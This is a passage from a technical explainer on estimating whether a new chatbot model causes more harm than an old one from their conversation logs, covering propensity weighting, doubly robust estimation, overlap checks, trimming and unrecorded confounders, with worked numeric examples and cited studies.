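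Overlap weights count each conversation in proportion to its chance of coming from the other log. They never exceed 1, so no single conversation can dominate. Li and colleagues prove that they give the smallest large-sample variance in this family if outcomes are equally variable in both groups. They help most when a lot of traffic appears almost entirely in one log. But they estimate the harm rate for traffic weighted toward requests common to both logs, not for B's traffic. If B attracts a new kind of request with a score of 0.98, each of those conversations gets a weight of 0.02. A regulator may be most worried about those requests, and would do better with an estimate for B's traffic that is reported with its uncertainty.

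### Balancing the covariates directly

Entropy balancing chooses weights directly to make the covariates match, whereas fitting a score doesn't guarantee a match. The analyst lists the quantities that should match, such as the share of health questions or the average length of the first message. An algorithm finds the weights for A's log that meet these targets exactly while staying as close to equal as possible. *A tutorial comparing different covariate balancing methods* (2020) notes that the user can specify any number of targets, although a solution may not exist if the list is long and the logs are very different.

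The resulting weights have the form exp(θ·x), the same form as the odds in a logistic regression. According to *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* (2021), entropy balancing can therefore be seen as another way to fit a propensity score, one that achieves balance even if the score model is wrong. In the example, entropy balancing again gives 0.194 and 0.75.

Zhao and Percival (2015), in *Entropy balancing is doubly robust*, proved that the method works if either the score follows a logistic model in the listed covariates or the outcome is linear in them. Harm rates may satisfy neither condition, because serious harms often depend on a combination of circumstances. Suppose 20% of B's conversations come from new accounts, 20% are about medication, and 12% are both. In A's log, each feature appears in 10% of conversations, independently of the other. Entropy balancing on the two shares will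 raise each to 20% but keep them independent, so only 4% of A's weighted conversations will have both features. If A causes 500 harms per 100,000 conversations when both are present and 10 otherwise, its balanced rate will be 29.6, while its true rate on B's traffic is 68.8.

A table of balanced covariates would show a perfect match in this case. The analyst can fix the problem by adding the combination to the list, but has to think of it first. Boosted trees may fit the combination without the analyst specifying it, though they don't guarantee an exact match on anything. Entropy balancing seems the better choice for a log with a dozen covariates that experts understand well, while a flexible score model makes more sense as a starting point when there are thousands of covariates extracted from text.

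### Predicting A's outcomes and combining the two models

Another approach leaves A's log unweighted and uses it to train a model, m(x), that predicts the chance that A causes harm in a conversation with covariates x. Averaging the predictions over B's log estimates the harm rate A would have had on B's traffic. In the example, m is 10 per 100,000 for ordinary conversations and 200 per 100,000 for sensitive ones, and the average over B's traffic is again 67 per 100,000.

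This method, called outcome regression, avoids extreme weights and is often more precise. However, it gives predictions even for kinds of conversations that A never encountered, with no warning that they are extrapolations. It also has to learn from the harms in A's log, which number only 290 in the example.

Doubly robust estimation uses both models. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2017), in *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects*, give a version for the effect on the treated, and for the two logs it becomes

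effect = (1/n_B) × [ Σ_B (Y − m(x)) − Σ_A w(x) × (Y − m(x)) ]

where w(x) is the odds weight, Σ_B is a sum over B's log and Σ_A a sum over A's. The first sum compares B's actual harms with the number that the model expects from A. The second tests the model on A's own log, weighted to B's mix, and subtracts its average error. The next table shows what happens when one or both of the models are wrong, in harms per 100,000.

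| Outcome model | Weights | From B's log | Correction from A's log | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: 29 for everything | Right | +24.6 | −38.0 | −13.4 |
| Right | Wrong: 0.25 for everything | −13.4 | 0 | −13.4 |
| Wrong: 29 for everything | Wrong: 0.25 for everything | +24.6 | 0 | +24.6 |
| 10% too low for sensitive | 10% too low for sensitive | −7.4 | −5.4 | −12.8 |

The doubly robust estimate is correct if either model is correct, but it equals the raw difference if both are useless. The last row is the most realistic. With the same 10% error, outcome regression alone would be off by 6 per 100,000, while the doubly robust estimate is off by 0.6. Its error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so two small errors produce a very small one. For the confidence intervals in Chernozhukov and colleagues to be valid, that product must shrink faster than one over the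 square root of the sample size. A very accurate score model can therefore make up for a crude outcome model, and vice versa.

*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) points out that a model of B's harms is unnecessary, because B's log already records how B did on its own traffic.

Flexible models also partly memorise their training data. A model that has memorised some of A's harms will have misleadingly small errors on A's log, which makes the correction term too small. Cross-fitting prevents this. The analyst divides the data into, say, five parts, trains both models on four, predicts for the fifth, and repeats this until every conversation has a prediction from models that weren't trained on it. With chatbot logs, all of a user's conversations should go into the same part, or the predictions may still reflect details memorised from that user's other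 conversations. Since the result depends somewhat on the random division, Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure many times and reporting the median or mean estimate. They used 100 repetitions in their own examples.

### The same calculation on real chatbot logs

Kireyev applied doubly robust estimation with cross-fitting to public logs from 15 language models. The study compared refusing with complying within the same model, and the outcome was whether the user sent another message. The score was the probability of a refusal given the first message, so refused conversations correspond to B's log and answered ones to A's.

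The paper traces one prompt through the calculation, a request for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin. It appears in ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, and the model refused nine times. In one of the nine, the outcome model gave the user a 29.3% chance of continuing if the model had complied. The user left, so this conversation adds 0 − 0.293 to the first sum. In the tenth, the model complied and the user left as well. With a score of 0.497 and a predicted chance of 37.1%, this conversation contributes −0.99 × (0 − 0.371) = +0.37, which corrects the outcome model for being too optimistic about such users. Over all 36,410 conversations, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 13.4 percentage points. (The formula in the paper's main text is the one for the pooled population; the worked example uses the one above.)

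Nine refusals in ten conversations would suggest a score of 0.9 and a weight of 9 for the answered one, but the fitted score gave it a weight of about 1. Ten conversations are too few to tell which weight is closer to the truth, but the gap shows how far smoothing can move a fitted score from the observed refusal rate, even for a prompt that repeats word for word.

The adjustment made a big difference for some models. For Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal in the raw data, but only 3 points less likely after adjustment. Models refuse risky prompts most often, and the people who send those prompts tend to leave early whatever the model replies.

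### Standard errors when users return

The interval from 0.65 to 0.99 ignored the correlation between conversations from the same user. Even a 12% increase in the variance would push the upper end past 1. If everyone who experienced a harm experienced exactly two, the variance would double and the interval would run from 0.59 to 1.08. If a single user who kept provoking B accounted for 40 of its 134 harms, the interval would run from 0.43 to 1.48.

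Clustered standard errors allow for this by adding up each user's contributions before squaring them. For the doubly robust estimate,

standard error = (1/n_B) × √( Σ over users of (sum of the user's terms)² )

where the term for one of B's conversations is Y − m(x) − effect, and the term for one of A's is −w(x) × (Y − m(x)). People who used both models have terms from both logs. Someone who provokes harms from A and B alike adds terms with opposite signs, which partly cancel.

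Clustering by user can greatly widen a confidence interval. In Kireyev's data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals seemed to make users 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue. Treating every conversation as independent gave an interval of 6.0 to 10.3. Clustering by user, identified in these logs by hashed IP address, made the standard error 6.55 times larger and widened the interval to −5.9 to 22.2. The 29,936 conversations carried about as much information as 700 independent ones. For GPT-4o on a similar set of risky prompts, clustering hardly widened the interval.

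The share of conversations from returning users doesn't predict how large the correction for clustering will be. Returning users supplied 76% of the GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations and 96% of the GPT-4.1 mini conversations, yet clustering made very little difference for GPT-4.1 mini. An analyst therefore has to calculate the correction, which requires a user identifier in the log. One of Kireyev's two sources had no such identifier.

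### When a router records its own probabilities

A similar weight appears in off-policy evaluation, which uses logs from one decision rule to estimate how another would have performed. Suppose a router sends each sensitive query to B with probability 0.2 and to A with probability 0.8, and records those probabilities. To estimate B's harm rate on all sensitive queries, an analyst gives each one that B answered a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. In general, the weight is the probability of the logged choice under the new rule divided by its probability under the old one.

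The router's 0.2 is a real chance, fixed by its code. After a complete switch, e(x) only describes the pooled logs, because anyone who wrote in the month before the switch could only have reached A. The score of 0.43 for sensitive conversations would fall if the analyst added another month of A's log. Rosenbaum and Rubin explain that in a randomised experiment, the score is a known function and the covariates include everything that influenced the assignment, but neither condition holds after a complete switch.

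Refusals fall in between. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Nobody records the probability of a refusal, so Kireyev had to estimate it.

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, August 2026) is a benchmark that measured how estimating such probabilities affects accuracy. Its tasks resemble choosing which 20% of customers should receive an offer. The logs were simulated from five datasets, so the exact probabilities were known. Plain inverse-probability weighting was off by more than 10% in 6.3% of the settings with the exact probabilities, and in 37% to 63% with estimated ones, depending on the model that produced the estimates. Having to estimate the probabilities reduced accuracy more than any other difficulty in the benchmark. Doubly robust estimates were barely affected, with a median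 relative error of 0.037 using the exact probabilities and between 0.036 and 0.042 using estimated ones.

The most flexible probability model hurt plain weighting most, because it produced more extreme weights. Bad probability estimates could also make the effective sample size, a common check on overlap, look best where the true overlap was worst. Dividing by the sum of the weights, as in step 4 above, gives some protection. On one small dataset with exact probabilities, it cut the error from 0.052 to 0.025.

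These failure rates probably overstate the problem for many logs, because Li's benchmark used a logging rule that was hard to reconstruct. Even the best estimates had a correlation of only 0.30 with the true probabilities. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky cite theoretical results showing that an estimated score can give more precise answers than the true one. Those results assume that the estimate converges on the true score, which it does with two categories of conversation and a million cases. But a harm comparison with thousands of covariates taken from text may be closer to Li's benchmark.

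Doubly robust estimation is therefore the safer default, but it needs a reasonable outcome model to offer this protection. When the benchmark used a cruder outcome model on one simulated dataset, the doubly robust error rose from 0.037 to 0.049, and the error of outcome regression alone rose from 0.036 to 0.099. A model of chatbot harms trained on 290 events could easily be crude. Reporting the simple weighted estimate next to the doubly robust one is useful because a large gap means that at least one of the models is poor. Agreement between the estimates is less informative. Kireyev points out that four estimators that mostly agreed all assume the recorded covariates are enough, so their agreement can't confirm that assumption.

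## Checking that the two logs contain comparable traffic

All of these estimates depend on A having handled the kinds of conversation that B now receives, a condition statisticians call overlap or positivity. If A rarely handled one of these kinds, a few old conversations must represent a lot of new traffic, and if A never handled it, A's log has no conversations to compare with the new ones.

Analysts can check for overlap in several standard ways. None of them uses the harm data, so analysts can revise the weights before seeing any results.

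### The standard diagnostics

The most common check is the standardised mean difference. It divides the gap between the two logs' averages by the typical spread within a log. For the share of sensitive conversations in the running example it is

(0.30 − 0.10) / √((0.30 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.90)/2) = 0.52

and after weighting it is 0, because the share is then 30% in both logs. By convention, a difference below 0.1 counts as balanced. *Research Attitude and Interest among Cancer Survivors with or without Cognitive Impairment*, a survey that used this threshold, also applied it to interactions between covariates. That is a sensible precaution. In the earlier example of new accounts asking about medication, entropy balancing matched both shares exactly, yet the combination still had a standardised difference of 0.30.

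The 0.1 threshold is too lenient for rare kinds of conversation. If a new use makes up 0.5% of B's traffic and 0.01% of A's, it is fifty times as common in B, but its standardised difference is 0.097, below the threshold even before weighting. If 1% of those conversations ended in harm, they would add 5 per 100,000 to B's overall harm rate.

Plotting the propensity scores of both logs shows where one has traffic and the other has almost none. For the effect on B's traffic, the relevant gaps are at the right-hand end of the plot, where scores approach 1. The plot doesn't show what kinds of conversations fall in a gap, so somebody has to read a sample of them.

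Extreme scores produce extreme weights, which summary figures can hide, so the analyst should look at the largest weights individually. In *Teaching hospitals and their influence on survival after valve replacement procedures*, three-quarters of the weights were at most 1.64, but the largest was 504.91. After weighting, the standardised difference in patient age between the hospital groups was still 0.27. Limiting the scores to between 0.1 and 0.9 reduced the largest weight to 9.95 and the largest remaining difference to 0.076. For two logs, it helps to divide each weight by the average weight, since the raw values depend on how much of A's log the analyst includes.

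The effective sample size summarises all the weights in one number, (Σw)²/Σw². It is the number of equally weighted conversations that would give about the same precision. In the example it is

250,000² / (900,000 × 0.1944² + 100,000 × 0.75²) ≈ 692,000

out of a million. Li and colleagues give a related formula for how much weighting inflates the variance of the whole comparison, and here the answer is only 9%, because B's smaller log limits the precision anyway. Both formulas assume that outcomes are equally variable everywhere. That is a poor assumption for harms, which are concentrated in a few kinds of conversation.

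Finally, the analyst can treat the score model as a classifier and measure how well it tells the two logs apart, usually with the AUC, also called the c-statistic. *Propensity score to detect baseline imbalance in cluster randomized trials* defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen treated subject has a higher score than a randomly chosen control. A value of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the groups perfectly. With ties counted as half, the example has an AUC of 0.60.

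### A new use that A had barely seen

Now suppose that 5% of B's traffic consists of agentic tasks, such as editing a set of files, in which the chatbot works through many steps on its own. Sensitive conversations still make up 30%, and ordinary ones make up the remaining 65%. In A's log, only 100 of the 900,000 conversations previously counted as ordinary were agentic tasks. Those 100 have to represent 12,500 of B's conversations, so each gets a weight of 125. The next table shows the diagnostics for this case and for the case where A's log has no agentic tasks.

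| Diagnostic | No agentic tasks in either log | 100 in A's log | None in A's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest standardised difference before weighting | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Largest standardised difference after weighting | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Largest weight, relative to the average | 3 | 500 | 3 |
| Effective sample size | 692,000 | 38,000 | 659,000 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

When A's log contains 100 agentic tasks, only the weights and the effective sample size show a problem. The balance check is perfect, and the AUC barely changes because it averages over all pairs of conversations, most of which are still ordinary. When A's log contains no agentic tasks, none of its conversations can receive a large weight for them, so the individual weights and the effective sample size look normal. The problem then shows up in the balance check, in a plot of B's scores, and in the sum of the weights,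 which is 237,500 although B's log has 250,000 conversations.

An effective sample size of 38,000 may not be enough, because harms are rare. Kireyev's refusal study required only 100, but it measured whether users carried on or left, and both are common. The effective sample size also doesn't show that a twentieth of the traffic depends on 100 conversations.

Suppose B caused 50 harms in its 12,500 agentic tasks, or 400 per 100,000, and its rates for the other two kinds are unchanged. Its overall rate is then 73.2 per 100,000. If none of A's 100 agentic tasks caused harm, A's weighted rate is 66.5 and B looks 10% more harmful than A. If one did, A's weighted rate is 116.5 and B looks 37% less harmful.

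The confidence interval does not show the problem in the first case. Calculated as before, it runs from 0.91 to 1.33, which is fairly narrow, because the formula uses the weights of the harms that occurred and none of them had a weight of 125. If A were exactly as harmful as B on agentic tasks, the true ratio would be 0.85, which is below the interval, and 100 agentic tasks would still produce no harms about two times out of three.

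### When the effective sample size misleads

In Li's benchmark, the effective sample size ranked logs by risk of error fairly well when the exact logging probabilities were known. One rule flagged a setting if the effective sample size was below 36% of the log, or if the log gave too little support to the choices under evaluation. In a new group of simulations, it flagged 21% of the settings. Plain weighting was off by more than 10% in 52% of the flagged settings and in 7% of the others. But the 36% threshold did not carry over to a second group with larger samples, where no estimate was off by more than 10%. Within a single log, which is all that most analysts have, the effective sample size was only weakly related to the error.

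A poor score model can give the highest effective sample size when the logs overlap least. In the running example, a model that has learned nothing gives all of A's conversations the same weight, so the effective sample size is at its maximum of 1,000,000. A high effective sample size is therefore reassuring only if the covariates also balance.

### What each remedy does to the question

The following table applies the usual remedies to the agentic example, with rates per 100,000. All but the last column assume that none of A's 100 agentic tasks caused harm.

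| Remedy | A's effective sample size | A's rate | B's rate | B's rate divided by A's | The same, if one of the 100 had caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,000 | 66.5 | 73.2 | 1.10 | 0.63 |
| Clip A's weights at 9 | 607,000 | 69.7 | 73.2 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Trim agentic tasks from A's log only | 659,000 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Trim them from both logs | 659,000 | 70.0 | 56.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
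| Overlap weights | 825,000 | 55.1 | 44.3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Count them as ordinary | 692,000 | 67.0 | 73.2 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

Every remedy restores the effective sample size, but the resulting estimates range from a 20% fall in harm to a 9% rise because the remedies compare different things.

Clipping, also called truncation, replaces any weight above a limit with the limit. A limit of 9 corresponds to a score of 0.9. Kireyev kept the scores between 0.02 and 0.98, which caps the odds weight at 49. In the example, clipping cuts the agentic share of A's weighted log from 5% to 0.4% while leaving it at 5% in B's. Clipping reduces variance but adds bias, and the bias here is large because the analyst is then comparing B's agentic tasks mostly with A's ordinary and sensitive conversations.

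Trimming discards conversations with extreme scores. *Moving the Goalposts* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2006) derives the cutoffs that give the most precise estimate of an average effect. If outcomes are equally variable everywhere, a unit with score e adds variance in proportion to 1/(e(1 − e)), and the best rule keeps units for which this quantity is at most twice its average among the units kept. For many distributions of scores, keeping everything between 0.1 and 0.9 comes close to the best rule. Although the exact rule discarded 2,363 of 2,675 people in a well-known set of job-training data, the variance was only 40% of that for the effect on all the trainees. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024), which reviews four decades of work with those data, concludes that when overlap is poor, trimming often matters more than the choice of estimator.

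An analyst shouldn't apply the 0.1 to 0.9 rule mechanically. In the example, ordinary conversations have a score of 0.15. Adding a second month of A's log with the same mix would improve the comparison, but it would also lower the score of ordinary conversations to 0.08, so the rule would discard all of them. The lower limit has no purpose when the target is B's traffic, since conversations with low scores get small weights. Even the upper limit depends on the sizes of the logs. Setting a minimum number of old conversations for each kind of new traffic is safer.

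Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that researchers disagree about whether to trim only the controls or both groups (*Average treatment effect on the treated, under lack of positivity*). Trimming only A's log is a mistake here because B's rate still includes the agentic tasks and A's doesn't. That is why that row of the table shows B as slightly more harmful, even though B was a fifth less harmful on everything the two logs share.

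Liu and colleagues also ran simulations with poor overlap. Trimming or clipping cut the typical error from 1.19 to between about 0.7 and 0.8 when the score model was right, and from 2.93 to between 1.0 and 1.6 when it was wrong. But they measured each method against its own target, so the smaller errors don't mean that the methods came closer to the effect on everyone treated. They warn that the choice of threshold is subjective and can change the result. This lets an analyst pick a favourable threshold, so the plan should specify it. They also warn that with a hard cut-off, the usual resampling method for confidence intervals isn't always valid.

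Overlap weights need no threshold. They reduce the agentic share of both logs to about 0.05%, so here they have nearly the same effect as trimming both. Liu and colleagues propose a variant for the effect on the treated that gives each control a weight of e² and leaves the treated group unweighted. Applied to these logs, it would raise the sensitive share of A's weighted log to 46%, compared with 30% in B's. A's rate would rise to 98 per 100,000, and most of the apparent improvement under B would come from this difference in sensitive traffic. Weighting B's log as well avoids this problem.

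Counting agentic tasks as ordinary conversations makes the covariates coarser. The target is still all of B's traffic, but the analyst now assumes that A would have caused harm in agentic tasks at the same rate as in ordinary conversations, 10 per 100,000. That is hard to believe, since in B's log, B caused fifty times as many harms per agentic task as per ordinary conversation. Merging categories makes more sense when the difference between them probably doesn't affect harm, as with two dialects of the same language.

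### Reporting the traffic that has no comparison

Trimming both logs removes 5% of B's traffic but 27% of its harms. This is a serious drawback in a safety study because new kinds of harm are most likely to appear in new uses. A company that reported only the trimmed ratio of 0.80 would leave out B's most dangerous use.

Crump and colleagues propose reporting the estimate for the whole population next to the more precise one for the subgroup. They also argue that a subgroup estimate can be enough when the aim is to find out whether a treatment harms anyone. This is a good argument for trimming when the result shows more harm. If B causes more harm than A on the overlapping traffic, the developer has a reason to act, whatever happens elsewhere. However, a good result on 95% of the traffic can't show that the rest is safe.

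The results should therefore list the removed traffic on its own line, with a rate but no comparison. In the example, a fair report would state that B's harm rate was 56 per 100,000 on 95% of its traffic, compared with an estimated 70 under A. On the remaining 5%, B's rate was 400 per 100,000 (95% interval roughly 300 to 530), and A's log has too little similar traffic for a comparison. The report should also describe the excluded conversations in words a regulator can understand, such as "agentic tasks" rather than "scores above 0.9".

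*A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) similarly separates the effect in the overlapping region from the effect outside it, and quantifies the uncertainty that comes from the second. An analyst can do a simple version by hand. If a is A's unknown harm rate on agentic tasks, A's rate on all of B's traffic is 66.5 + 0.05a, so B is less harmful overall only if a is above 134 per 100,000. After seeing no harm in 100 of A's agentic tasks, the analyst can rule out only rates above about 3,000 per 100,000. A's overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 66.5 to about 216, a range that includes B's 73.2. To show with the same confidence that a is below 134, the analyst would need about 2,200 of A's agentic tasks, all without harm.

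It is then right not to give an overall estimate. Some audiences will still want a single number, but producing one requires an assumption about how A behaves on agentic tasks, and the report should state that assumption openly.

### Why more covariates make overlap harder

With three kinds of conversation, an analyst can find the gap by looking at a table. A real log may have a thousand covariates, with the gap spread thinly across all of them. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) explains that researchers add covariates to make it more plausible that they have recorded every confounder, but each addition can also help predict which group a unit belongs to, and these small differences accumulate.

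The next table shows how quickly this can happen. It assumes independent, normally distributed covariates, each with a standardised difference of only 0.1 between the logs. The effective sample size is the theoretical value for a million of A's conversations.

| Number of covariates | AUC | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 905,000 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 368,000 |
| 300 | 0.89 | 50,000 |
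| 1,000 | 0.99 | 45 |

Each covariate is at the edge of what analysts usually accept as balanced, but with a thousand of them the two logs have almost no comparable traffic. The effective sample size computed from an actual log would be misleadingly higher than 45, because the old conversations that most resemble B's are so rare that even a million may not include any. A thousand covariates is not an extreme number, since Kireyev represented the text of each first message by 1,024 numbers.

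D'Amour and colleagues prove a more general version. Suppose the logs are the same size, the covariates are uncorrelated with a standard deviation of 1, and all scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Then the gap between the two logs' means, averaged over the covariates, is at most 0.84 with ten covariates and 0.084 with a thousand. The limit is looser when covariates are strongly correlated, as numbers derived from the same text may well be, because each covariate adds less separate information about which log a record came from.

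They also show that if a classifier can identify the source with accuracy c, at most (1 − c)/0.1 of the conversations can have scores between 0.1 and 0.9, the range that trimming would keep. That is at most half of them at 95% accuracy and a tenth at 99%. Trimming isn't much help when so little traffic would remain, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest trying to remove information about the source from the covariates instead, where it isn't needed to control for confounding.

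### When a perfect classifier doesn't matter

The analyst can remove such information only if it is unrelated to harm. Suppose the developer redesigned the app on the day of the switch, and a new button inserts "Help me with" at the start of most first messages. A classifier will find the phrase and separate those messages from A's almost perfectly. If the button changed nothing else, the phrase has no effect on harm, and the analyst can delete it from the text and fit the scores again. Keeping it would not help, and *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* points out that variables that affect only the treatment can increase the variance of the estimate.

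The decision is less clear if the button also attracted people who had never used a chatbot before. The phrase would then partly identify inexperienced users, who may be at greater risk, and deleting it would make it harder to control for that difference. Zhu and colleagues note that researchers sometimes keep variables that seem related only to the source, to lower the risk of dropping a real confounder.

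Leaving information out of a score model can make two groups look more comparable than they are. *Utility of automated data-adaptive propensity score method for confounding by indication* compared two treatments for narrowed neck arteries, a stent and open surgery. Score models that included surgical risk had c-statistics of at least 0.94, and the two groups' scores barely overlapped. Without that information, no model exceeded 0.80, and models based on insurance claims alone showed much better overlap. The overlap improved because the claims-only models lacked data on surgical risk, which was the main difference between the patients and an obvious reason for them to do badly.

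If a classifier separates the logs easily, the analyst should find out which features it uses and ask experts whether those features could affect harm. The date is the hardest case, because it may well be related to harm. The analyst can partly test other features using B's log. If a feature doesn't predict harm under B after controlling for the other covariates, it may not have mattered under A either, though A could have had a weakness that B's developers fixed.

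The overlap condition can also be formally relaxed. D'Amour and colleagues explain that the groups need to overlap only in a prognostic score, which summarizes all the information in the covariates about the outcome. For the two logs, this score could be the predicted chance that A causes harm. New-looking conversations would then be comparable to any old ones with the same predicted risk, even if their subjects were very different. This works well for the button, because an analyst can tell without new data that an inserted phrase is harmless. For agentic tasks, the analyst would have to predict A's harm rate from the same 100 conversations, which were already too few.

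## Whether the recorded variables capture the differences that matter

Even with good overlap, weighting matches the two logs only on the recorded variables. People whose conversations look alike in the data may still differ in something that affects harm. If the mix of those people changed between A's month and B's, the weighted comparison will be wrong.

In the running example, A caused 200 harms per 100,000 sensitive conversations. Suppose this is an average over two groups. A ninth of A's sensitive conversations came from people in an acute crisis, and the harm rate in those was 1,000 per 100,000. The rest came from people with everyday worries about health or relationships, and the rate in those was 100 per 100,000. In B's month, only an eighteenth of the sensitive conversations came from people in an acute crisis, and neither log records which ones did.

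A's rate on its own sensitive conversations: 1/9 × 1,000 + 8/9 × 100 = 200

A's rate on B's sensitive conversations: 1/18 × 1,000 + 17/18 × 100 = 150

A's rate on all of B's traffic: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 150 = 52

The weighted comparison used a harm rate of 200 for sensitive conversations, which gave A an overall rate of 67. B's rate is 53.6, so B looked 20% less harmful than A when it was 3% more harmful on the same traffic. The error can also go the other way. If the share of acute crises had doubled to two ninths, A's correct rate would have been 97, and B would have cut the harm rate by 45%.

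None of the earlier checks would reveal this. The share of sensitive conversations still balances perfectly and the effective sample size is still 692,000. Doubly robust estimation also gives 67, because both of its models use the same covariates.

The size of the error equals the sensitive share of B's traffic multiplied by the change in the share of acute crises and by the difference those crises make to A's harm rate.

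0.3 × (1/9 − 1/18) × (1,000 − 100) = 15

An unrecorded factor doesn't bias the estimate if it is equally common in both logs within each recorded category, or if A's harm rate doesn't depend on it. For example, a large shift from laptops to phones doesn't bias the estimate if phone users are harmed as often as other users.

### What drives harm and what a log contains

The next table compares the main influences on harm with what a log contains before the model's first reply.

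| Influence on harm | What the log may contain | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The wording of the request; past violations of the rules | Whether a question about poison comes from a novelist or a poisoner |
| Vulnerability | The topic; anything the user discloses | Illness, isolation or despair that the user doesn't mention |
| Skill | Account age; past activity; how complex the request is | Whether the user would notice a wrong answer |
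| Stakes | The task; the product; business or personal account | Whether anybody will act on the answer |
| Attempts to provoke the model | Known tricks for getting past safeguards; repeated prompts | New tricks; tests by researchers or journalists |

Users' vulnerability matters, but it often becomes visible too late to use as a covariate. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, by whether they could distort users' beliefs or lead users to hand over their value judgments and personal decisions. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, and the risk generally rose with vulnerability. But the classifier read whole conversations. In one group of severe cases, users revealed abuse, isolation or suicidal thoughts over 15 to more than 300 exchanges. A covariate can only use information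 available before the first reply, when many of these users had not yet written anything about their situation.

Skill makes a difference even among people doing the same task. In *Learning curves*, a report on Claude's use in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was still about 3 points within the same narrow task, and about 4 after further controls for the model, the type of use and the country. These figures measure success rather than harm, but experienced users plausibly also recognise more bad answers, and account age is at least easy to record.

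A language model can extract further covariates from text. For *Economic primitives*, an earlier report in the same series, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude questions about anonymised transcripts to measure the user's skill, the complexity of the task, the autonomy given to the model, its success, and whether the user's purpose was work, study or something personal. An analyst comparing A with B could ask some of these questions about the first message alone, but not the one about success, because that depends on the model's replies.

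### Users choose models, and models attract users

When people can choose among several models, they match the model to the task. Among paying Claude users, Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model, handled 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. For every additional $10 in the hourly wage of the workers who normally do a task, the share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points. Among developers who reach the models through their own software, it rose by 2.8 points. A raw comparison of Opus with a smaller model therefore reflects differences in the tasks as well as the models. Jin and Syrgkanis add that in coding, a developer's familiarity with a project may affect both which assistant they use and whether its fix works, and a log may not record that familiarity.

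When a new model replaces the old one for everyone at once, users can't choose between them, but they still decide whether to come back and what to ask. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude's consumer site, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes part of this to winter holidays and to a wave of new, more casual users. Anthropic also released new versions of Opus in November and February, so an analyst who knew only the release dates might have attributed any change in harm to the models. Topic labels would capture most of this particular shift, and reweighting could then correct for it.

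Changes within a topic are harder to correct for, and Sharma and colleagues found some. They classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe risk to users' judgment became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The riskiest topics became more popular, but the rate of risk also rose within them. An evaluator who weighted on topic alone would have left the rise within topics in the estimate and attributed it to the new models.

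Sharma and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. Signs of vulnerability rose too, and they couldn't tell whether more vulnerable people were giving feedback or people had become more willing to disclose their problems. Better models might also have led to fewer complaints about basic failures, leaving troubled conversations as a larger share of the feedback. The rise was spread over several months rather than concentrated at the release date, so they think the new models can't fully explain it. The crisis example has the same problem, but here the data are real and the right answer is unknown.

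### Turning the first message into covariates

The text of the first message is the most informative thing in the log. The simplest way to use it is to assign topic labels, which a regulator can understand. But topic labels can hide an important distinction, as Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen show with posts on Chinese social media in *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching* (2020). To study what happens to users after censors delete one of their posts, they looked for nearly identical posts that the censors had missed. Two posts about a large public march can have the same topic even if one describes a protest and the other a holiday parade, and censors are much more likely to delete the one about the protest.

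Matching on the probability of censorship (the propensity score) would separate those two posts, but it could pair a post about a protest with a pornographic one that censors were equally likely to delete. Such a match is valid in theory because the propensity score balances the covariates on average, but nobody can read the pair and judge whether it is a good match. Roberts and colleagues therefore match on both topic and probability, then read a sample of the pairs. They found that censored users were more likely to have later posts censored.

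A moderation score, a classifier's rating of how risky a message is, has a similar weakness. In Kireyev's refusal study, a request for Python code to "destroy world" and an exam question about facial nerve damage both scored about 0.012.

An embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, contains more of the message. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An analyst can use these numbers as covariates or to find near-duplicates, which are pairs of messages with almost identical embeddings.

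Defining a near-duplicate takes judgment, and the definition strongly affects which pairs are matched. In *Matching with Text Data*, Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2018) tried 130 combinations of a text representation and a distance measure on 3,361 articles from Fox News and CNN. Thirteen combinations found no matches. The other 117 found between 41 and 1,605 pairs each, and 77% of the 30,647 distinct pairs were found by only one combination. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review, warns that the estimated effect can depend on such choices. Mozer and colleagues had people rate 505 pairs for similarity, which worked well because readers can easily tell whether two articles cover the same event, but it is much harder to rate whether two strangers asking for diet advice are at equal risk.

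Adjusting with standard embeddings can even make an estimate worse. In *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019) simulated outcomes for real Reddit comments, so they knew the true effect was 1.00. The unadjusted estimate was 1.24. Adjusting with embeddings from BERT, an early language model, gave −15.0 or −14.1, depending on the estimator. When they retrained BERT to predict both the treatment and the outcome, the estimates were 1.07 and 1.15. Embeddings have improved a lot since then, but the experiment is a good reason to test one on simulated outcomes before relying on it.

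### What an embedding may leave out

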